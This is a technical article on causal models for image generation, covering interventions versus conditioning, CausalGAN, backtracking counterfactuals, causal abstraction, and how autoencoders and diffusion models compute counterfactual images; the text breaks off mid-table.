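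The error came from reproducing the data, so a better fit would not have helped. Without further assumptions, the observed frequencies show only that the share of young faces with heavy makeup after the intervention lies between 14 and 67 per cent. Chen and colleagues knew the correct figure because they had created the confounding themselves.

### Which features may change

When someone in the face model grows older, the hair may turn grey but the gender must stay the same. According to Pan and Bareinboim, changing a person's gender should preserve age and hair colour, and turning the hair grey should preserve age and gender. In each case, only the changed factor and its descendants may change.

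An intervention may change the descendants of the variable it sets, but it doesn't have to. Here, intervening on age raises the probability of grey hair from 32 to 40 per cent, so 60 per cent of the aged faces still have no grey hair. An editor that turned every aged head grey would be as wrong as one that never did.

Changing an effect does not change its causes. In the collection, 75 per cent of grey-haired people are old ($0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75$). If everybody dyed their hair grey, only 60 per cent of grey-haired people would be old, the same share as in the population. A generator that adds wrinkles when given "grey hair" has conditioned on hair colour instead of intervening on it.

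Many generators let the user choose each label separately, for example by switching the age label to "old" and leaving the hair label as it was. In the face model this amounts to two interventions, setting age to old and holding each person's hair at its present colour. If everyone were aged in this way, 32 per cent would have grey hair instead of 40. *Causal Adversarial Network for Learning Conditional and Interventional Distributions* (2020) notes that choosing labels independently discards the relationships between them. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) draws the same contrast, calling an edit non-causal if it changes only the target attribute and causal if it passes the change on to related attributes.

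Holding the hair fixed is a legitimate way to isolate the effect of age on the picture that does not pass through hair colour. Someone studying how much wrinkles alone make people look older might want this. But it does not show how a population would look if everyone were old, and a word like "older" may not make clear which of the two someone wants.

### Moustaches

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) was an early system that distinguished conditioning from intervening. It uses two adversarial networks. The first produces labels such as "male", "smiling" and "moustache" in causal order, with a small network for each label that receives the label's parents and random numbers. The second turns the complete set of labels into a face.

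The researchers conditioned on a moustache by generating many sets of labels and discarding those without one. They intervened by fixing the moustache label at 1 and letting the network produce the other labels as usual. Their graph has an arrow from "male" to "moustache", so adding a moustache should not change anyone's gender, and 42 per cent of the faces should still be male after the intervention, as in CelebA. As expected, conditioning produced only men with moustaches, while intervening produced both men and women with them.

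| Label set to 1 | Its cause in the graph | How common the cause is after conditioning | After intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moustache | Male | about 100% | 42% |
| Lipstick | Male | about 0% | 42% |
| Mouth slightly open | Smiling | 76% | 48% |
| Narrow eyes | Smiling | 59% | 48% |

These percentages come from the dataset and the graph, not from counts of generated faces. Kocaoglu and colleagues showed about ten faces for each case and acknowledged that this may be too few to reveal the differences in smiling. The moustache and lipstick images are clearer evidence because the two operations give very different results there.

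Intervening in the other direction shows why the arrows between labels matter. Setting the gender label to "female" should produce women without moustaches, because the moustache label depends on gender. In a generator without these arrows, the moustache label would keep its old frequency, so some of the women would have moustaches.

Kocaoglu and colleagues assumed the graph, and assumed that no hidden variable affects two of the labels. They could not have used the data to correct an arrow that pointed the wrong way. They trained the label network on a version of the graph with an arrow between every pair of labels, and again with all those arrows reversed. Both versions matched the label frequencies almost perfectly. But in the reversed graph "male" is an effect of "moustache", so intervening to add moustaches would make nearly everyone male.

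### Strawberry ostriches

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, applied the idea to photographs that had only a class label, such as "ostrich". They trained three networks, one each for an object's shape, its texture and the background, and combined the outputs with a fixed formula:

$$I = m \odot t + (1 - m) \odot b.$$

Here $m$ is a mask that is close to 1 inside the object and close to 0 outside it, $t$ is the texture, $b$ is the background, and $\odot$ multiplies the arrays pixel by pixel. Each network takes its own class label, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, allow a billion combinations. One is an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry in front of a diving scene.

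The graph has no arrows between shape, texture and background, so changing one does not change the others. In nature they do depend on each other, since ostriches usually have feathers and are rarely underwater. Sauer and Geiger removed those dependencies to train image classifiers that would not rely on texture or background. On handwritten digits whose colours matched their labels during training but not in the test, adding the new images to the training data raised a classifier's accuracy from 35.9 to 95.1 per cent. On ImageNet photographs, switching from backgrounds typical of an object's class to random ones lowered a classifier's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. After training with the new images, the drop was 3.3 points.

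Training images can be useful without matching what a camera would record. The formula pastes an object onto a background without adjusting the object's lighting to its new surroundings or adding the shadow it would cast.

Despite the name, not all of these pictures are counterfactuals. Sauer and Geiger define a counterfactual image as one made by changing a label while keeping the noise fixed, which agrees with the definition used here. But they describe their procedure in two ways. In one, the three networks receive the same noise and only the labels vary, which produces different versions of one generated picture. In the other, each network also receives fresh noise, which produces an interventional image with no original picture to compare it with.

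### Combinations missing from the data

Reweighting photographs worked for the aged faces because the collection contained both old women and old men. In general, the weight for a photograph with $X = x$ and $Z = z$ is $P(Z = z) / P(Z = z \mid X = x)$. CelebA has no photographs of women with moustaches to reweight, so for that combination the denominator is zero and the factor $P(I \mid X = x, Z = z)$ in the formula is undefined.

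Kocaoglu and colleagues' guarantee for CausalGAN assumes that every combination of labels has a positive probability, but they note that CelebA violates this assumption. Their pictures of women with moustaches are extrapolated from men with moustaches and women without them. They report that CausalGAN could extrapolate this way provided they did not train it for very long, so the pictures depended partly on when training stopped.

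The interventional image can still be well defined. Some women have moustaches, and a camera could photograph them. Kocaoglu and colleagues also mention blue eagles, which do not exist, but someone could dye an eagle and photograph it. We lack data about the image mechanism $f_I$ at those values, so generators that match on every combination in the data can differ there.

A single factor can also take a value outside its training range. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), a diffusion model had learned to generate coloured digits on coloured backgrounds. The method reproduced a pink digit on a black background, even though black was a new background colour, because it lay between those seen in training. With a white background, which lay far outside the training colours, the samples degraded into speckled noise.

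Assumptions about structure can let a model generate some combinations that are missing from its training data. Sauer and Geiger point out that an ordinary variational autoencoder cannot draw a green zero if every zero in its training data is red. Their own system can, because it assumes that colour and shape come from separate mechanisms. This assumption is safe for digits but less so for a strawberry-textured ostrich. Sauer and Geiger could not check such pictures with the Inception Score, a standard measure of the quality of generated images, because the pictures fall outside the range of natural images.

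Even correct assumptions may not be enough. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, consider a laboratory with pictures of untreated cells, of cells given drug $a$ and of cells given drug $b$, but none of cells given both. If the drugs act on separate parts of the causal process, the missing distribution follows from the others:

$$P_{ab}(I) \propto \frac{P_a(I)\, P_b(I)}{P_0(I)},$$

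where $P_0$ describes the untreated cells. A generator learns only approximations of the distributions on the right, and these are worst for the pictures that are rare in all three, which may be just the ones that the combination makes common.

They measured the effect using points on a plane instead of pictures. Each intervention stretched the cloud of points in one direction, so combining them should have stretched it in both. The output of a diffusion model trained on 10,000 points was a distance of 0.39 from the correct distribution, compared with 0.11 when the researchers replaced what the model had learned with exact formulas. In a similar test where the combined cloud lay well inside the training data, the trained model's distance was only 0.07. An existing method for correcting sampling errors increased the distance in the first test to as much as 2.82, because it amplified the model's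 own errors.

Soiffer and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on artificial photographs of rooms. When rooms with both a couch and a coffee table were rare in the training data, the combined samples never showed the two together and were often severely warped. They describe training data in which about 95 per cent of the rooms in each condition contained only that condition's object and under 2 per cent contained both. With those proportions, the formula itself assigns about 99 per cent of the probability to rooms with a single object, so the missing pairs are weak evidence of failure, but the warping is a failure in any case. They limit their conclusion to diffusion models trained in the standard way and suggest that models designed to represent objects or causes separately may do better.

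## Which change does an instruction such as "make her older" pick out?

"Make her older" specifies a result but not how to bring it about. Suppose someone has a studio portrait of a woman of 35 and wants to see her at 65. At least four changes to the world could satisfy the request, and each would produce a different photograph.

| What changes | Age of the woman in the portrait | What the camera records |
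|---|---|---|
| The photographer waits thirty years | 65 | Her aged face, in later clothes and probably through another camera |
| She is born thirty years earlier | 65 | An aged face with a different childhood behind it, in the same studio |
| A make-up artist adds wrinkles and a grey wig | 35 | Signs of age on the face of a 35-year-old |
| A woman of 65 takes her place and copies the pose | 35 | Somebody else |

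A woman's age in a photograph is the date of the photograph minus her date of birth, so changing either date can make her 65. Make-up can make her look 65 without changing her age, which breaks the assumption in Pan and Bareinboim's model of faces that anyone could read the labels off the image without error. Replacing her with a 65-year-old sitter changes the exogenous noise. The new portrait can show what 65 looks like in that pose, but it is not a counterfactual image of the first woman.

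### Total cholesterol

The same difficulty arises for any variable defined from other variables. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, where total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Researchers who know only about the total might recommend low-cholesterol diets and then find that the results vary from diet to diet. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) report a similar conflict in real trials in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Some experiments that used diets to change total cholesterol found that a higher total lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found the opposite.

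| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium can mean a risk of 10 per cent if HDL is high, or 80 per cent if LDL is high. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, which puts the risk in the whole population at 48 per cent. The same intervention can therefore lower the risk or raise it. People who already have a medium total have a risk of 61 per cent, which is an average across those with high HDL and those with high LDL, and neither way of intervening would produce it.

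Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when it fixes the defined variable without specifying the values of the underlying causes. They consider four ways to report its effect: give the whole range of possible effects, average over the range using prior probabilities, answer "can't tell", or pick a single number from the range. A randomised drug trial does the last of these, which is misleading because its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on the defined variable might have had the opposite effect on the outcome.

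The ambiguity matters only for some effects. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease with a medium total cholesterol is 30 per cent whichever kind of cholesterol is high, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. But its effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous because the risk is 90 per cent with high HDL and 20 per cent with low HDL.

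Few effects depend as much on how a change is made as an image does. Both ways of making the woman 65 give the same answer to whether she has reached a pension age of 65. But her portrait also depends on how much sun she has had, whether she smoked and when she grew up, and her age alone does not determine any of these.

### Consistency between levels of description

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the problem into a condition on two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simplified. A function $\tau$ converts each detailed state into a simplified one, as addition converts two cholesterol levels into a total. A second function $\omega$ converts each detailed intervention $i$ into a simplified intervention. The simplified model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

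$$\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))}$$

for every intervention $i$ that the detailed model allows, where $L$ marks the low, detailed level and $H$ the high, simplified one. The left side intervenes in the detailed model and then simplifies the outcome. The right side simplifies the intervention first and carries it out in the simplified model. Both routes must lead to the same distribution. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes a stricter version that requires the two routes to agree for each setting of the noise.

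Suppose that two low-level interventions, $i$ and $j$, count as the same high-level one, so that $\omega(i) = \omega(j)$. The right side is then the same for both, so the left side must be too. A high-level intervention is therefore well defined only if every low-level way of carrying it out has the same high-level effects. Total cholesterol fails this test in the first version of the example but passes it for heart disease in the second.

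In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) likewise warn against replacing several variables with their sum when the same sum can lead to different outcomes. They also object that Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose $\omega$ freely. Some choices of $\omega$ can make two models each count as a simplification of the other, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in one and the two variables are unconnected in the other. Beckers and Halpern prevent this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$.

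The brightness of an image, defined as the average of its pixel values, shows how the condition applies to pictures. Suppose an image has four pixels, with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and someone wants to raise its brightness from 0.4 to 0.5.

- Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7.
- Multiplying every pixel by 1.25 gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75.
- Brightening only the lighter pair gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

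The gap between the dark and light pairs is 0.4 after the addition, 0.5 after the multiplication and 0.6 after the selective edit. A viewer who responds to contrast will react differently to each image, so the instruction "set the brightness to 0.5" is ambiguous for that viewer.

For a suitable light meter, it is not. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can be legitimate causal variables when $n$ quantities $W_j$ affect $m$ quantities $Z_i$ through weighted sums, and every $W_j$ has the same total influence $a$ on all the $Z_i$ together. The averages then satisfy

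$$\bar{Z} = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar{W} + \text{noise}.$$

If $W_j$ are the pixels of a screen and $Z_i$ are the readings of several light sensors, the average reading depends only on the screen's overall brightness. The condition fails if the sensors give more weight to the centre of the screen, because moving light towards the centre would then raise their readings without changing the overall brightness.

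Two summaries of an image can also constrain each other. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, summarised by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves overlap in a quarter of the grid, so painting the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. Only joint settings of the two numbers make sense, because setting one doesn't leave the other free to take any value. "Old" and "wrinkled" may overlap in a similar way if both summarise the same patches of skin.

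### Averaging over the ways

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, propose a way to keep using summaries that fail the test. They treat a high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones. Each low-level option keeps its population probability, given the high-level value and the variable's own causes.

For total cholesterol, "medium" would then mean high LDL with a probability of 73 per cent and high HDL otherwise. The resulting risk of heart disease is 61 per cent, the same as among people who happen to have a medium total. This answer is definite, but it depends on the population's habits as well as its biology. If people changed their diets, the "effect" of medium cholesterol would change even though their bodies worked as before. Under this reading, "make her older" means choosing at random from the ways people in the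 data came to look old, so its meaning depends on whose photographs the data includes.

A summary that loses information can also require new arrows in the causal graph. Xia and Bareinboim imagine two insurers that sell the same two cheap plans. Claims succeed 90 per cent of the time under one plan and 10 per cent under the other. The better plan makes up 80 per cent of the cheap plans sold by the first insurer and 20 per cent of those sold by the second. If a customer is given "a cheap plan", a claim therefore succeeds 74 per cent of the time at the first insurer and 26 per cent at the second. The insurer affects claims only through the plan, but a model that records only that the plan is cheap needs an arrow directly from the insurer to the claim.

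Xia and Bareinboim tested this with images of coloured digits that they summarised as "light" or "dark". A network with the extra arrow became more accurate as it saw more images, while one without it never learned the correct answer.

### Race and sex

The face model in the previous section treated gender as a variable with two values. Rubenstein and colleagues say that an intervention in a model should correspond to something people could physically do, at least hypothetically. For example, someone could make a light bulb dark by flipping the switch or removing the bulb. It is hard to say what physical act would correspond to an intervention on race.

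The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that race is not a trait that can be switched while the rest of a person stays fixed. She and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument to sex and machine learning in 2020. Causal models often include arrows from sex to other features of a person's life, and using $do$ assumes that the mechanism behind each arrow can change separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. The features make up the category, much as pixels make up a bar for Chalupka and colleagues, so there is no separate mechanism to replace. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart concluded in 2021 that social categories often may not allow counterfactual manipulation.

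This objection is about more than ambiguity. Specifying both components of total cholesterol removes the ambiguity about what to change, but specifying physical features would not do the same for race if the social meaning of those features is part of the category.

Changing only the skin tone of the woman in the portrait gives a picture of her with different skin. Changing her hair, features and clothes as well replaces more of what made it a picture of her. A different ancestry would mean different parents, and it is doubtful that the picture would then show the same person, so there is no clear individual to hold fixed during abduction.

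One reply is to intervene on the cues that viewers see rather than on the category. In 2020, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated matched series of faces that differed in chosen attributes, such as skin tone or hair length, and used human observers to check what had changed. They then tested gender-classification programs on these faces. The experiment linked the programs' errors to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas an earlier study of ordinary photographs had linked them to gender and skin colour. Denton and colleagues had used a similar approach in 2019 to find which facial characteristics influence a smile-detection program.

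These experiments answer a well-posed question. A program's response is an effect of the image, and a precisely described change in skin tone can alter that response whatever race is. "Skin tone" is still ambiguous in a smaller way, since more pigment, dimmer light and a shorter exposure all darken the same pixels but affect the background differently. The results also do not measure the whole effect of race. A program could be unaffected by skin tone and still work worse for one group because of hairstyles common in that group, or because its training photographs of that group were badly lit.

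Medical images offer fewer cues of this kind. A chest X-ray does not show skin tone, and the race in a patient's record is a social category. Researchers have edited X-rays to match a different recorded race and scored the results, but when a classifier assigns the new label, this shows only that the edited image contains features the classifier had learned to associate with that label. Sex is somewhat easier, because an edit to breast tissue or heart size has a physical meaning. However, such an edit changes only one part of the anatomy, and changing the patient's chromosomes or recorded sex would not have the same effect on the scan.

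### Keeping the mechanisms and changing the past

Suppose someone asks of the portrait, "If she looked older here, what else would be different?" A natural answer is that she would probably have been born earlier. A grey wig could also make her look older, but few people would think of it. People who give the natural answer are reasoning backwards from the supposition to its likely causes. Psychologists have found that people tend to reason this way when asked about the causes of an imagined change, but mostly not when asked about its effects.

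*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes an alternative to intervention. In a deterministic model, an event could have gone differently only if a mechanism or the exogenous noise had been different. An intervention changes the mechanism, while a *backtracking counterfactual* changes the noise, preferably to values close to the original ones, to make the supposition true.

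Their worked example uses the mechanisms

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := X + U_Y, \qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z.$$

For example, let $X$ be the thickness of the pen stroke in a handwritten digit, $Y$ its brightness and $Z$ how bold the digit looks, all in arbitrary units. One digit has $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$, so its noise values are $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$. If its brightness had been 3, backtracking would require $U_X + U_Y = 3$, so at least one of these two noise values must change.

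| Answer | Thickness | Brightness | Boldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervention on brightness | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, changing only $U_Y$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, changing only $U_X$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtracking, changing both equally | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

To choose among these answers, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a *backtracking conditional*, $P_B(u^* \mid u)$, which gives the probability of each alternative noise setting $u^*$ when the actual one is $u$. If it is a normal distribution centred on the actual values, with independent variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ for the two terms, the most probable thickness is

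$$1 + \frac{r}{1 + r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_Y^2}.$$

The answer is 1.5 if the variances are equal. It approaches 2 if the variance of $U_X$ is much larger than that of $U_Y$, and 1 if it is much smaller. Someone has to choose these variances, because they describe which alternatives count as close, not how often each kind of digit occurs.

Backtracking also differs from looking up other digits with a brightness of 3. If all the noise terms are standard normal, those digits have an average thickness of 1.5 and an average boldness of 4.5. Backtracking with equal variances gives the same thickness but a boldness of 3.5, because it keeps this digit's $U_Z = -1$.

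Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, apply the idea to images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter. To produce a brighter version of a digit, their method makes the stroke both brighter and thicker, whereas an intervention on brightness would leave the thickness unchanged. The noise that determines the rest of the digit's appearance does not need to change, because it does not affect the brightness.

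The difference can be larger for "make him older". The young man in Pan and Bareinboim's face model has $U_Y = 1$ and $U_F = 1$, and making him old by intervention leaves him a man. Under backtracking, he can be old only if $U_Y = 0$. But $U_Y$ also enters the gender mechanism, $F := U_F \oplus U_Y$. If $U_F$ stays at 1, $F = 1 \oplus 0 = 1$, and the picture shows an old woman. Keeping him a man requires changing $U_F$ as well.

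This result depends on how the model encodes the noise. The gender mechanism could instead use one noise term when $U_Y = 0$ and another when $U_Y = 1$, as the hair mechanism does with age. With suitable probabilities, this version fits the same data, but changing only $U_Y$ would turn the young man into an old woman with probability 0.4. The intervention leaves him a man in both versions.

Backtracking can also change which events count as causes. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers a well-known puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If an intervention stops Billy from throwing, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle. But if the closest situation in which Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle doesn't break, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of its breaking.

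Some suppositions have no backtracking answer because no setting of the noise can make them true. If one variable always equals another, for example, only an intervention can make them differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that two models give the same backtracking answers whenever they produce the same outcomes from the same noise, even if their causal arrows point in opposite directions. They see the two kinds of counterfactual as suited to different tasks. A doctor needs backtracking to ask what in a patient's history would have had to be different for a scan to look normal, but needs an intervention to ask how the scan would look after a treatment.

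## How does a generative model compute a counterfactual image?

A generative model can compute a counterfactual image if researchers train it as the image mechanism of a causal model. The computation follows the same three steps as the patient and drug example: abduction, action and prediction. Pawlowski and colleagues call a causal model built from neural networks a *deep structural causal model*. Researchers draw its causal graph themselves, then train a network for each variable on images with labelled factors, or *attributes*. They usually also assume no confounding.

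### Updating the attributes

Changing one attribute may change others, so the model first works out the full set of attributes for the new image. In Pawlowski and colleagues' images of handwritten digits, the thickness $t$ of the pen stroke affects the brightness $b$ through

$$b := 191\, s(0.5\,U_b + 2t - 5) + 64, \qquad s(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

The function $s$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the brightness always lies between 64 and 255. Suppose a digit has thickness 2.5 and brightness 183. Solving the equation for the noise gives $U_b \approx 1$, so the digit is brighter than is typical for its thickness. If its thickness had been 3.5, its brightness would have been $191\, s(2.5) + 64 \approx 241$. A typical digit of that thickness, with $U_b = 0$, has brightness 232.

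This formula generated the dataset. A deep structural causal model has to learn an approximation of it, usually with a reversible normalising flow.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Patients with a severe pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down than standing. In a causal graph with an arrow from effusion to view, adding an effusion can therefore change the view as well. In cases where the graph implied a new view, a classifier found the requested effusion status in 82.7 per cent of the images, whether the researchers let the view change or kept it fixed. But the images with a new view were harder to turn back into the originals.

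Many experiments treat the attributes as causally unrelated, so that only the chosen one changes.

### One pixel, worked through

Let $x$ be the original image, $a$ its attributes and $a^*$ the new attributes. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder estimates a code $z$ from $x$ and $a$. The decoder uses $z$ and $a$ to predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel. The image mechanism is

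$$x := \mu(z, a) + \sigma(z, a)\, e,$$

where $e$ is a random number for each pixel, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The exogenous noise of the image therefore has two parts. The code $z$ describes its larger unlabelled features, and the residual $e$ accounts for whatever the decoder's prediction misses. Pawlowski and colleagues compute the counterfactual in this order:

1. Encode the image to obtain $z$.
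2. Compute the residual, $e = \dfrac{x - \mu(z, a)}{\sigma(z, a)}$.
3. Decode the same $z$ with the new attributes and put the residual back: $x^* = \mu(z, a^*) + \sigma(z, a^*)\, e$.

Suppose one pixel has the value $x = 0.62$, and the decoder predicts $\mu = 0.60$ and $\sigma = 0.04$. The residual is $(0.62 - 0.60)/0.04 = 0.5$. With the new attributes the decoder predicts $\mu^* = 0.40$ and $\sigma^* = 0.06$, so the new value is

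$$x^* = 0.40 + 0.06 \times 0.5 = 0.43.$$

Using the mean alone would give 0.40, and doing this for every pixel tends to blur the image. Drawing a new residual would give a value between 0.34 and 0.46 about two-thirds of the time, which makes the image grainy. Keeping the old residual preserves fine detail from the original image.

In their experiments, Pawlowski and colleagues kept $\sigma$ constant, which simplifies the formula to

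$$x^* = x + [\mu(z, a^*) - \mu(z, a)].$$

For the same pixel this gives $0.62 + (0.40 - 0.60) = 0.42$. The decoder supplies only the difference, which is added to the original image. Each residual is tied to its position in the image, so if the new attributes move an outline, traces of the old one can remain.

The encoder returns a range of plausible codes, so repeating the calculation with several of them gives several counterfactual images.

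### Hierarchical autoencoders

Pawlowski and colleagues' autoencoder worked on low-resolution images. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has many layers of codes instead of one. The decoder receives the attributes at every layer, but the distribution of the codes does not depend on the attributes, so the codes still count as exogenous noise. The residual works as it did in the earlier model.

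They compared the two designs on handwritten digits, making random changes to thickness, brightness and the digit itself. The average error in brightness fell from 9.6 with the older design to 2.2 with the new one, and the share of images showing the correct digit rose from 89.5 to 99.2 per cent. With a stronger training penalty on its code, the older design reached 98.3 per cent, but its brightness error grew to 15.6. The hierarchical model also produced sharp brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels.

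### When the decoder ignores the attributes

During training, the code and the attributes always come from the same image. If the code for a portrait of a 35-year-old woman already contains her age, the age label adds no information, and the decoder can learn to ignore it. To generate the same woman at 65, the model gives the decoder a label for 65 and a code that still indicates 35. If the decoder relies on the code, the new portrait looks almost the same as the old one, perhaps with a few faint wrinkles.

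*The Causal Round Trip* (2025) describes an ideal encoder that returns exactly the exogenous noise, which is independent of the parents. An ordinary training objective does not guarantee this. *CEPAE* (2026), which deals with time series instead of images, adds a penalty on the entropy of the code. A code that can hold less information has less room to duplicate information in the labels.

A decoder can also link an attribute to features that should not change with it. In early tests, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, found that changing a person's smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses. They reduced this by giving the generator four more labels (male, wearing lipstick, bald and wearing a hat) and holding those labels fixed.

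De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that a decoder could produce new images with the specified attributes from random codes but still ignore the attributes when it produced counterfactuals. They added a second stage of training to fix this. They trained classifiers to predict the attributes from real images, then made counterfactuals with randomly chosen attributes and adjusted the autoencoder until the classifiers detected those attributes in the results. A constraint kept the autoencoder from becoming worse at modelling the real images.

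The improvement was measured with the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image that should have an attribute than to a random image that should not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Attribute changed | Images | AUC before the second stage | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Brain scans | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Pleural effusion | Chest X-rays | 0.72 | 0.98 |
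| Recorded race | Chest X-rays | 0.58 | 0.87 |

The value of 0.58 means that the race label had almost no effect on the original decoder's output. The later values probably overstate how well the method works, because the classifiers that scored the images had also guided the training. An autoencoder can learn to produce images that score well on a particular classifier without making the change a radiologist would expect.

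Researchers still use this two-stage approach. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) builds on a version that guides the second stage with a network that outlines structures in the image.

### What other generators recover

| Image mechanism | What abduction recovers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | A code and a residual for each pixel | An encoder estimates the code, and arithmetic gives the residual |
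| Adversarial network | A code | An encoder, trained together with the generator, estimates it |
| Diffusion model | An array of noise the size of its input | The model runs its steps in reverse, with some error |
| Normalising flow | An array of noise the size of its input | The model runs backwards, exactly except for numerical error |

In the adversarial version, the encoder and the generator train together against a discriminator. The discriminator receives an image, a code and the attributes, and predicts whether the encoder produced the code from a real image or the generator produced the image from a random code. Pawlowski and colleagues proposed this design but did not test it. They note that Dash and Sharma later repeated the experiment on digits with such a model and obtained comparable results. The encoder only approximately reverses the generator, and this version has no pixel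 residual to restore the details that the encoder misses.

Diffusion and flow models instead invert the image under its old attributes and regenerate it under the new ones, as *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* describes. Inversion counts as abduction here because the generator is a mechanism in a stated causal model.

For a diffusion model, let $x_t$ be a version of the image with noise level $t$, and let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, a)$ be the network's estimate of the noise in it. The schedule $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to almost 0 for pure noise. Each step of the inversion first estimates the clean image,

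$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, a)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

and then combines it with the estimated noise at the next level:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, a).$$

No step adds random numbers, so the same image always leads to the same final array $u$. Running the steps in reverse from $u$ with the old attributes should recover the original image, and would recover it exactly if the noise estimates were perfect. Running them in reverse from $u$ with $a^*$ instead gives the counterfactual.

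Abduction finds the noise with which a particular decoder would reproduce the photograph's pixel values, so the recovered noise depends on the decoder as well as the photograph. In the one-pixel example, the residual of 0.5 measures how far the pixel was from one decoder's prediction. If another decoder, trained on the same photographs, predicted a mean of 0.58 with the same standard deviation, the residual would be 1.

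De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues built a second model in which the distribution of the codes depends on the attributes. The code is then an intermediate effect of the attributes instead of exogenous noise. An intervention on the attributes changes the code too, so the model has to infer a separate layer of noise behind the code and hold that noise fixed. Both models fit the same images, but only the second lets an intervention change the code.

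### Semantic abduction

Diffusion noise preserves the layout of an image better than its meaning. Rasal and colleagues call recovering this noise, the array $u$, *spatial abduction*, and argue that $u$ alone cannot keep a face's overall character steady through the later steps. They add a compact code $z$, which an encoder extracts from the image and the network receives at every step. *Semantic abduction* first recovers $z$, then inverts the image to find $u$, given $z$ and the original attributes. Rendering the counterfactual keeps $z$ and $u$ and changes only the attributes.

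They tested this on handwritten digits with four attributes: the digit, its thickness, brightness and slant. When they left every attribute unchanged, the semantic version reproduced the originals with about a quarter of the spatial version's error. But when they changed the digit, a classifier recognised the new one in only 83.0 per cent of the semantic images, compared with 96.3 per cent of the spatial ones. This is probably because the code contained some information about the old digit. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the code is independent of the attributes, or that training leads to a unique code.

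To make the attributes count for more, they use *classifier-free guidance*, a standard technique for diffusion models. During training, an empty token, written $\varnothing$, sometimes replaces the attributes, so the network learns to estimate the noise with and without them. When rendering, the model exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, a^*) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)].$$

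With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary estimate with attributes, and larger values push the image further towards those attributes. On the digits, a weight of 1.5 raised the semantic version's accuracy from 83.0 to 97.7 per cent, but it also made the error in reproducing unchanged images almost seven times as large, because the rendering steps no longer retraced the inversion.

Rasal and colleagues found the same trade-off in 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The next table shows the results of adding or removing glasses. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how reliably a classifier found the requested result. The amount of change is the LPIPS distance between the reconstructed original and the counterfactual. The last column is the average pixel error after making the change and reversing it.

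| Method | F1 score for glasses | Amount of change | Error after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, no guidance | 94.1 | 0.119 | 0.084 |
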